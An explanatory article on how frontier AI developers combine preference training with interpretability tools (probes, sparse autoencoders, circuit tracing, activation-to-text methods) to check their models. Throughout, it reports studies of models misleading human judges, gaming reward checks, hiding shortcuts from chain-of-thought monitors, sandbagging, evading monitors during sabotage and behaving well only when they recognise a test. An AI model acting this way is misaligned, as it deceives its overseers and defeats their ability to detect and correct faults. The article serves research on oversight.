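# Which frontier AI developers invest in interpretability, and which do not

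## Preference training, interpretability and the proposal to combine them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People often say that these companies make their models safe by using preference training and checking the results with interpretability. Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that people, or AI judges standing in for them, prefer. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, including how it computes those answers. Since preference training acts on what a model writes, interpretability could in principle catch problems that preference training misses.

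Most of these models are language models, large neural networks that take in text as a sequence of word fragments, called tokens, and predict the next token. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it computes. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

### Preference training

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model can only continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with only the initial training, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, an executive order and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through preference training and other later stages of training, answers in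 two sentences.

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they have people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to give answers that score higher.

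The reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

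Training looks for scores that make the choices people really made as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, that means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is σ(1.0), about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the loss, which falls to 0.05 if the gap widens to 3.

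The optimisation step then has its own objective, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out as follows, with $\pi$ for the model under training and $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ for the model as it was at the start:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and τ sets its strength. Developers need the penalty because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and a model trained too hard on a proxy ends up giving bad answers that score highly. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. If A and B were the only possible answers, equally likely at first, and A scored 1.0 higher, A's probability would rise to 73%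 with τ at 1 and to 98% with τ at 0.25.

These formulas don't depend on how the model arrived at A. If A is wrong but reads well enough to win the comparison, optimisation still pushes it to 98%. Likewise, a model that only appears good receives the same reward as a model that is good, as long as the two write the same answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects both the correctness of a model's output and people's approval of it. They trained two models of about 7 billion weights with ordinary RLHF, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and asked people to judge the results within three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. After RLHF, the judges approved more of the output, by 14.3 percentage points in programming and by 6.0 or 9.4 in reading, depending on the reward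 model, but correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead, but the reading model learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and the programming model learned to write faulty code that still passed the judges' own tests. Because the models were small and the judges had little time, these figures are a poor guide to how often current products mislead people.

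### Probes

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers only have to design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms a model learns from it. Interpretability researchers study those mechanisms either by starting from a concept, such as deception, and looking for it inside the network, or by taking the network apart and then working out what the pieces do.

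Probes start from a concept. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. Researchers run the model on many examples with and without the property, record the vector of activations $h$ at one layer, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{s} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

gives the probability that the property is present. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) applies such a probe to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe takes the 3,584 activations at the last token of a physics question, before the model answers, and predicts whether the model's answers will be sensitive to a shortcut. Its score peaked at 0.760, at layer 18 of 28, against 0.651 for a classifier that had only the words of the question. The activations therefore carried some information that the wording did not, though not a great deal.

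Probes also need very little compute. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) lists one with 5,377 parameters, and in its preliminary comparison, probes of this kind outperformed separate, full language models used to classify the text. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers began using probes in 2016 to diagnose what information a network holds and only later used them for safety monitoring, which some leading developers have since adopted.

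In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested what a probe can add to reading a model's output. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a hint towards one option. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes the model would have chosen that option anyway. The written result can look the same in both cases, with the same option, a plausible argument and no mention of the hint. Probes on the activations at the end of the argument distinguished these cases better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full text. Probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano. That fits a finding by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, that models often settle on an answer before they write out any reasoning. Output tests could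 also show whether the hint changed the answer, by repeating each question without it, but the tester would have to know what to remove.

How well a probe works depends on the examples used to train it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to recognise deceptive arguments. The probes were more than 90% accurate on their best models, but no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had detected a deliberately planted fault in another model almost perfectly, with a score of 99.3%. It did no better than guessing on misleading answers that RLHF had produced by accident. This is a problem for using interpretability to check preference training, because the check is meant to catch accidental faults.

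### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders do not require anyone to name the property beforehand. They address the basic problem that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour is called a feature.

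A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a long list of coefficients $c$, and a decoder adds up the dictionary's directions $f_i$ in those amounts:

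$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $M$ and $b$ are learned. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\alpha \|c\|_1}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

The reconstruction term penalises any difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity term penalises the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. Without this term, the network could use hundreds of directions for every token, and nobody could interpret the result. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, since the sparsity term alone would make every coefficient zero. Some versions drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the K largest coefficients, as *Position* (2025) explains.

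Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and pictures. Others related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and when the researchers turned these up or down, the model's output changed to match. A list of active features may include something nobody was looking for, whereas output tests cover only what testers thought to check. *Position* argues that sparse autoencoders are best suited to this kind of discovery.

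Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, since a model needs some concept of lying to follow a story about a liar. The dictionaries are also incomplete. Theirs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may leave as much as 35% unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which replacing real activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary reduced performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A search that finds no sign of deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

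### Circuit tracing

Features show which concepts are active, but not how one leads to another. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, tries to recover the steps. The researchers first train a substitute for part of the network, built from readable features instead of neurons. They run one prompt through it and draw a graph of the active features. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

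$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. They prune the graph down to the links that matter most for the output. Because the substitute may not work the way the original does, they then go back to the original model, suppress the features in question and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". In an example more directly relevant to safety, they asked the model for the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it the answer a person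 had got by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find intermediate steps that would lead there.

The researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also did not explain attention patterns, which govern how a model moves information between words, until *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to do so. In the cosine example, the researchers already suspected what they would find, and an auditor without that suspicion would have a harder job.

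### Hubinger's proposal

The idea of joining the two techniques is older than most of these tools. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared ways of training a powerful system safely. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. His seventh proposal is "narrow reward modeling + transparency tools". Developers choose a particular problem or domain and use human feedback to train a reward model together with an agent that pursues the reward. They also train the agent to halt when it meets a situation too unlike its training. They then inspect the internals of both networks with transparency tools and use what they find in further training.

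Developers would use the tools to look for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour in the agent or the reward model. Hubinger suggested verifying that the reward model does no optimisation of its own and that the agent is myopic, meaning that it pursues reward only within the current step or episode. Inspection would also give developers what the interpretability researcher Chris Olah has called a "mulligan", the chance to throw a bad model away and start again before anyone uses it.

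Hubinger saw several ways for this to fail. The human feedback might not be good enough, partly because an agent might trick people into thinking it was doing a good job, an effect Wen and colleagues later measured. The people inspecting the model get no help from it, unlike in some of his other proposals. Checking for myopia might only be practical with short-term rewards, which would limit what the system could do, and confining it to one domain limits it further. He raised his most serious doubt when discussing a related proposal, in which people inspect a model only after training. He thought such an inspection was unlikely to catch a deceptive model, because the model could be actively trying to fool the tools. Preventing deception would probably require checks during training.

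Frontier developers build general-purpose models, so none of them follows this proposal as Hubinger wrote it. The common account of AI safety includes only the pairing of preference training with interpretability, and often describes interpretability as just a check on the finished model, the arrangement he trusted least.

### Two meanings of transparency

Hubinger uses "transparency tools" to mean tools for seeing inside a model. In discussions of AI companies, "transparency" more often means telling the public how a company trains, tests and safeguards its models. A developer can have either kind of transparency without the other. Templeton and colleagues published millions of features from inside Claude 3 Sonnet, but withheld the model's size and left the units off some of their plots, citing safety and competition. A company could publicly release a model's weights and describe its training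 at length without ever having studied what the model computes.

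## What the claim about the whole industry says and how to test it

The common account of AI safety combines three claims: every frontier developer uses preference training, every one invests in interpretability, and they use interpretability to check the results of preference training. Each claim could be false while the others are true. For example, a company might use preference training and run a respected interpretability group whose findings never reach the people who train its products. Only the third claim would be false for that company.

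A claim about every developer also depends on which companies count as developers. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a recurring report card, outside experts graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. They did not grade Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but any test of the claim should include it. According to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot reported in October 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

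### Preference training across the industry

The premise about preference training is the easiest to confirm. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to use RLHF on language models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among the materials for post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training.

Meta, xAI, Alibaba and Z.ai have also described some form of preference training, but in documents from 2024 and 2025 that cover older models, and their methods may have changed since. For Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model on human comparisons and also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on the compared pairs, without reinforcement learning. Alibaba used a reward model trained on human preferences for some of the open-ended tasks in Qwen3's training. Z.ai combined human feedback with rules and AI judges for GLM-4.5.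 In its model card for Grok 4, xAI reported using human feedback, automatic checks and grading by other models.

DeepSeek's account is more recent, and its method differs more from the textbook one. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company says it no longer uses reward models that only turn an answer into a number. For tasks that software cannot easily check, it prepares training data with rubrics that describe what a good answer should contain, and has a "generative reward model" reason about each answer before scoring it. The model being trained also serves as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles at once. DeepSeek reports that the method needs very few human annotations.

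The model that DeepSeek releases receives these preferences second-hand. The company first trains more than ten specialist models, for mathematics, programming and other domains, and then trains a single student to imitate them. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ for the specialists and $w_i$ for the importance of each, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big).$$

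Here the KL term pulls the student towards its teachers on answers the student has written, whereas in ordinary RLHF it keeps a model close to its starting point.

Moonshot does something similar. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on an earlier Kimi model, explains that the model judges its own answers on subjective tasks such as creative writing, comparing them in pairs against internal rubrics. The company's abstract for *Kimi K3* (2026) also gives reinforcement learning a prominent place in post-training, but does not say who or what judges the answers.

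Both methods are preference training with AI judges, so the premise holds for all the companies above. The narrower claim that developers train their models on *human* preferences is less accurate than it used to be. People still write or approve the rubrics and supply some examples, but they see few of the answers the model is rewarded for. A model that judges its own answers may also miss the errors it made when writing them, which gives developers more reason to want a check that doesn't rely on the model's opinion.

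### Rewards from automatic checks

Preference training also has a smaller place in post-training than it once had, because developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks that software can mark. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The learned score from a reward model gives way to a plain test:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if answer } y \text{ passes the check for task } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

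For a mathematics problem, the check may compare the final answer with a known one. For a program, it may run a set of tests. DeepSeek trains its specialists with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has the model attempt the same task several times and rewards each attempt relative to the group. In its simplest form, the training signal for attempt $i$ out of $G$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

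If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two successful attempts get a signal of +0.75 and become more likely, while the six failures get −0.25 and become less likely, without anyone having to prefer one attempt over another.

Developers divide the work between the two kinds of reward roughly by subject. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases wherever they suffice and its generative judge for the rest, and Moonshot did the same for Kimi K2. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on problem-solving and theorem-proving data as well as on human preferences. The amount of computing power that goes to each kind is unknown. Moonshot told the press that it used significantly more computing power in post-training for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for Kimi K3, but did not say how much went to tasks with automatic checks.

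Automatic checks remove the human judge a model might mislead, but the model can still learn to exploit the check. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to solve honestly. The model cheated on graded tasks. On ordinary requests it behaved no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that a grader would score its response, and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. A developer that used interpretability only to look for the effects of preference training could miss this kind of behavior, so a fair test of the industry has to count interpretability checks on any part of post-training.

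### Five tests for interpretability

"Invests in interpretability" and "uses it as a check" are too vague to test as they stand. Five signs make them more definite.

| Test | Evidence that passes | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The developer's own staff publish studies of what models compute internally | The company pays for or praises other people's studies |
| Tools | It builds probes, sparse autoencoders or similar tools for the models it offers to users | It studies only small models or those of other companies |
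| Release and monitoring | It uses the tools when deciding whether to release a model, or runs them while people use it | It tests only what the model writes and does, or studies the internals later out of scientific interest |
| Training | What the tools show leads it to change the data, the rewards or the training plan | It inspects only the finished model and leaves the training as it was |
| Policy | Its safety framework commits it to using interpretability on stated occasions | It calls interpretability promising or a research priority |

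The research and tools tests show whether a developer invests in interpretability, and the other three show whether that investment affects its models. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, passes the first two, but it is not evidence that anyone at the company consulted the features it found before releasing a model.

The training test needs the most care, because a developer may have good reasons not to meet it fully. In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm may learn not to set off the monitor. Developers can still pass the test more safely by using a tool to find the cause of a problem, correcting the data or the task, and retraining without including the tool's output in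 the reward.

Passing the policy test is weak evidence by itself, because a developer could later weaken or drop its promise to use interpretability. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done this with earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. Reviewers for the index also questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning, on the grounds that "detection is not prevention". In the release test, a probe on live traffic therefore counts for more if the developer also explains what happens after an alarm.

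Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey on safety practices, and the other four companies did not. A company that publishes little may still do interpretability work that outsiders never hear about. The strongest evidence that a company fails is a long, detailed account of how it checked a model, if that account includes no work on the model's internals. If a company has published no detailed account, it is fair to conclude only that it has not shown that it passes.

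### Money, staff and papers

Spending would be the most direct measure of investment, but frontier developers do not publish interpretability budgets. Even an auditor with full access to their accounts would have trouble isolating the figure, because interpretability researchers use the same computers as other teams and some also work on training or testing. Spending is also a poor guide to how much a developer uses its interpretability tools. Training a dictionary of millions of features takes a great deal of computing power, while a probe takes almost none and may be the only tool that runs on every conversation.

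Staff counts are rough even for the field as a whole. *Reverse engineering*, part of Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse-engineering networks, and Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* adds 30 to 60 for other approaches. Neither figure is broken down by company. The researcher Lee Sharkey is named in both, so adding the two figures may count some people twice. *Other interpretability* also names the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who presumably don't work on it full time.

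Papers are easier to count, but a count favours companies that publish readily and gives a student's project on a small model the same weight as a tool for a commercial one. Counting published tools is also imperfect, since a company can release one that its own safety staff never use. Each of these measures provides some evidence of investment, but none shows whether the work affects a product.

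### Chain-of-thought monitoring as a hard case

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers have a second model read this text and flag signs of cheating or deception. The test results depend heavily on whether this counts as interpretability, because a company can do it without any knowledge of activations.

The case for counting chain-of-thought monitoring as interpretability is that the text is part of how the model reaches its answer. Each word the model writes becomes input for the next, so on a long problem it uses the text as working memory. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the method as a way to monitor a model's "internal reasoning" and says it is often far more effective than watching only what the model does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni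 and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls it a new but fragile opportunity for safety. The method can also reveal a bad motive behind a good-looking answer, which is what interpretability is commonly said to do.

A model's written chain of thought can leave out what decided its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by giving models hints to test questions and checking whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These figures may make written reasoning look worse than it is. Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps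 without being named in them, and that for some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that the hint test counted as unfaithful. But a reader of those explanations would still not learn about the hint, whereas the probes that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained could detect its influence from the model's activations.

Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, and that in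 other tests the written reasoning helped monitors find problems they would have missed without it.

#### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by the frequency of words related to hacking. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that tend to go with shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%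 to 36.4%.

A simplified example shows why this happens. Suppose that a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and the model loses 0.5 whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The average rewards are then

$$\text{open shortcut: } 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.6, \qquad \text{silent shortcut: } 1.$$

The penalty makes honesty better than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut is better than either. A larger penalty would not help, because it doesn't apply to silent shortcuts.

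In a comparable run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate after Google hid the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty made the other model mention them less often. The penalised model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training, so a monitor reading its reasoning could have caught many of them. But someone who looked only at the 61% fall would have mistakenly thought the model was improving.

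OpenAI researchers had seen the same effect in a deliberate experiment reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). A little training against a chain-of-thought monitor made models more capable and better behaved, but too much led them to hide their intentions while still cheating at a significant rate. Penalties that don't target misbehaviour can also make a model's reasoning harder to follow. In an example from *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a length penalty led a model to track coin flips in unclear abbreviations.

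Probes can have this problem too. If developers rewarded a model for low readings on a deception probe, the model might learn to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect. The model's text is more exposed to the problem, because ordinary training already acts on that text all the time.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a loss of monitorability (roughly, how much of a model's misbehaviour a monitor can catch) that was not caused by such an accident. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, the company found Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out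 sabotage.

According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra controlled its chain of thought in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI tested one monitor that received only the reasoning, one that received only the actions, and one that received both, which is the kind it uses in production. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also cites the card as saying that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even for the monitor that received both.

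These results are limited because most of them come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When it gave the model secret mathematics problems to solve on the side, a monitor looking for them caught every one. Written reasoning therefore remains informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, but Astra can do more without it than earlier models could. Google's models may have a similar capacity. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, which went unnoticed at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

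#### The narrower usage

OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought, and it names activation monitoring as one alternative in its system card. Google lists probes and chain-of-thought monitors as separate safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute likewise separates interpretability from chain-of-thought monitorability. Counting chain-of-thought monitoring as interpretability would also make the claim about the industry almost trivial, since any developer could satisfy it by asking one model to read another's reasoning.

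From here on, interpretability therefore means methods that examine a model's activations or weights. It excludes chain-of-thought monitoring, so a developer cannot pass any of the five tests just by reading its models' written reasoning. This definition matters most for OpenAI, which has built much of its monitoring around the chain of thought and would look considerably stronger if that work counted.

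## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use interpretability

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish research on what their models compute, and all three have built interpretability tools for models they sell. They differ in how much those tools affect the models people use. Anthropic uses its tools to examine new Claude models before release, and has used one to trace a fault to the model's training data. Google DeepMind has put much of its effort into probes that need little compute and monitor Gemini for misuse. OpenAI checks its models mainly by their behaviour and written reasoning, and in November 2026 it brought in a specialist company, Goodfire, to study the models' internals during training.

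| Test | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Tools | Passes | Passes | Passes, on older models |
| Release and monitoring | Passes on both | Passes on monitoring | Not shown |
| Training | Passes in part | Not shown | Not shown, though Goodfire's project aims at it |

### Anthropic's "MRI for AI"

Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company from the start. One of them, Chris Olah, had already worked on reverse-engineering neural networks at Google and then at OpenAI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this history in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay arguing that developers should learn to understand their models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful.

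Amodei wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of finding a tendency to lie, a drive for power, gaps in a model's safeguards and many other faults. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet that developing the complete scan would take five to ten years, which means 2030 at the earliest, but he thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If he was right about both, companies would run such systems for about three years or more without the scan.

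Amodei noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were doing some interpretability work and urged both to put more resources into it. He warned that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to customers who need explanations, such as mortgage lenders, who are legally required to explain their decisions, and said competitors who disliked this should invest too. He didn't want governments to require interpretability tests yet, because it was unclear what a law should require. He did want them to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, which would have suited Anthropic because it had many such practices to disclose.

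### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Later in 2025, Anthropic had a problem that its interpretability researchers could help with. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it could misbehave, and found that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

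Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction in the activations that strengthens a property when researchers add it and weakens the property when they subtract it. A common recipe starts with two averages: $\bar{h}_{\text{test}}$, the mean activation on prompts that look like tests, and $\bar{h}_{\text{real}}$, the mean on prompts that look like ordinary use. The vector is the difference between them, and researchers subtract it from each activation $h$ while the model works:

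$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v.$$

The constant α sets the strength. An α of 1 turns the average test activation into the average ordinary one, and an α of 0.5 moves it halfway there.

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time when the evaluation-awareness vector was subtracted. This doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The subtraction only partly removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so the rate might have been higher if it had suspected nothing. But pushing activations away from their normal values can also damage a model and cause bad behaviour. Even so, the result makes it hard to accept the original 0% without question.

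Anthropic could have tried to write more convincing tests instead. Google DeepMind expects this to work only for a while, since better models will recognize even the better tests. Its researchers value steering because it has different weaknesses from convincing tests, so a model that gets around one method won't necessarily get around the other.

### Natural language autoencoders

Steering works only for a property that researchers already have in mind. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method without that restriction. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as turning activations into text that people can read directly, whereas trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing.

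The technical account is by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They make three copies of a language model. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. Another, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The last, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the verbaliser's text and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

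$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\big].$$

The reconstructor receives only the text, so it can recover the activation only if the verbaliser puts information about it into words. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning with $-\|h - R(z)\|_2^2$ as its reward, so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.

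The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the two networks could in theory develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from this starting point. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

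To measure how much the text captures, they use the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2\big]}.$$

A reconstructor that always output the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Initial training on summaries gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished versions reach 0.6 to 0.8. The text is therefore still missing 20 to 40 percent of the variation. These results are in roughly the same range as those of the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues built for Claude 3 Sonnet.

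#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. As with Sonnet 4.5, one question was whether the model knew when it was being tested. This time the researchers could look for suspicions that the model never wrote down. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion. However, the text the method produced from its activations described the scene as constructed to manipulate it.

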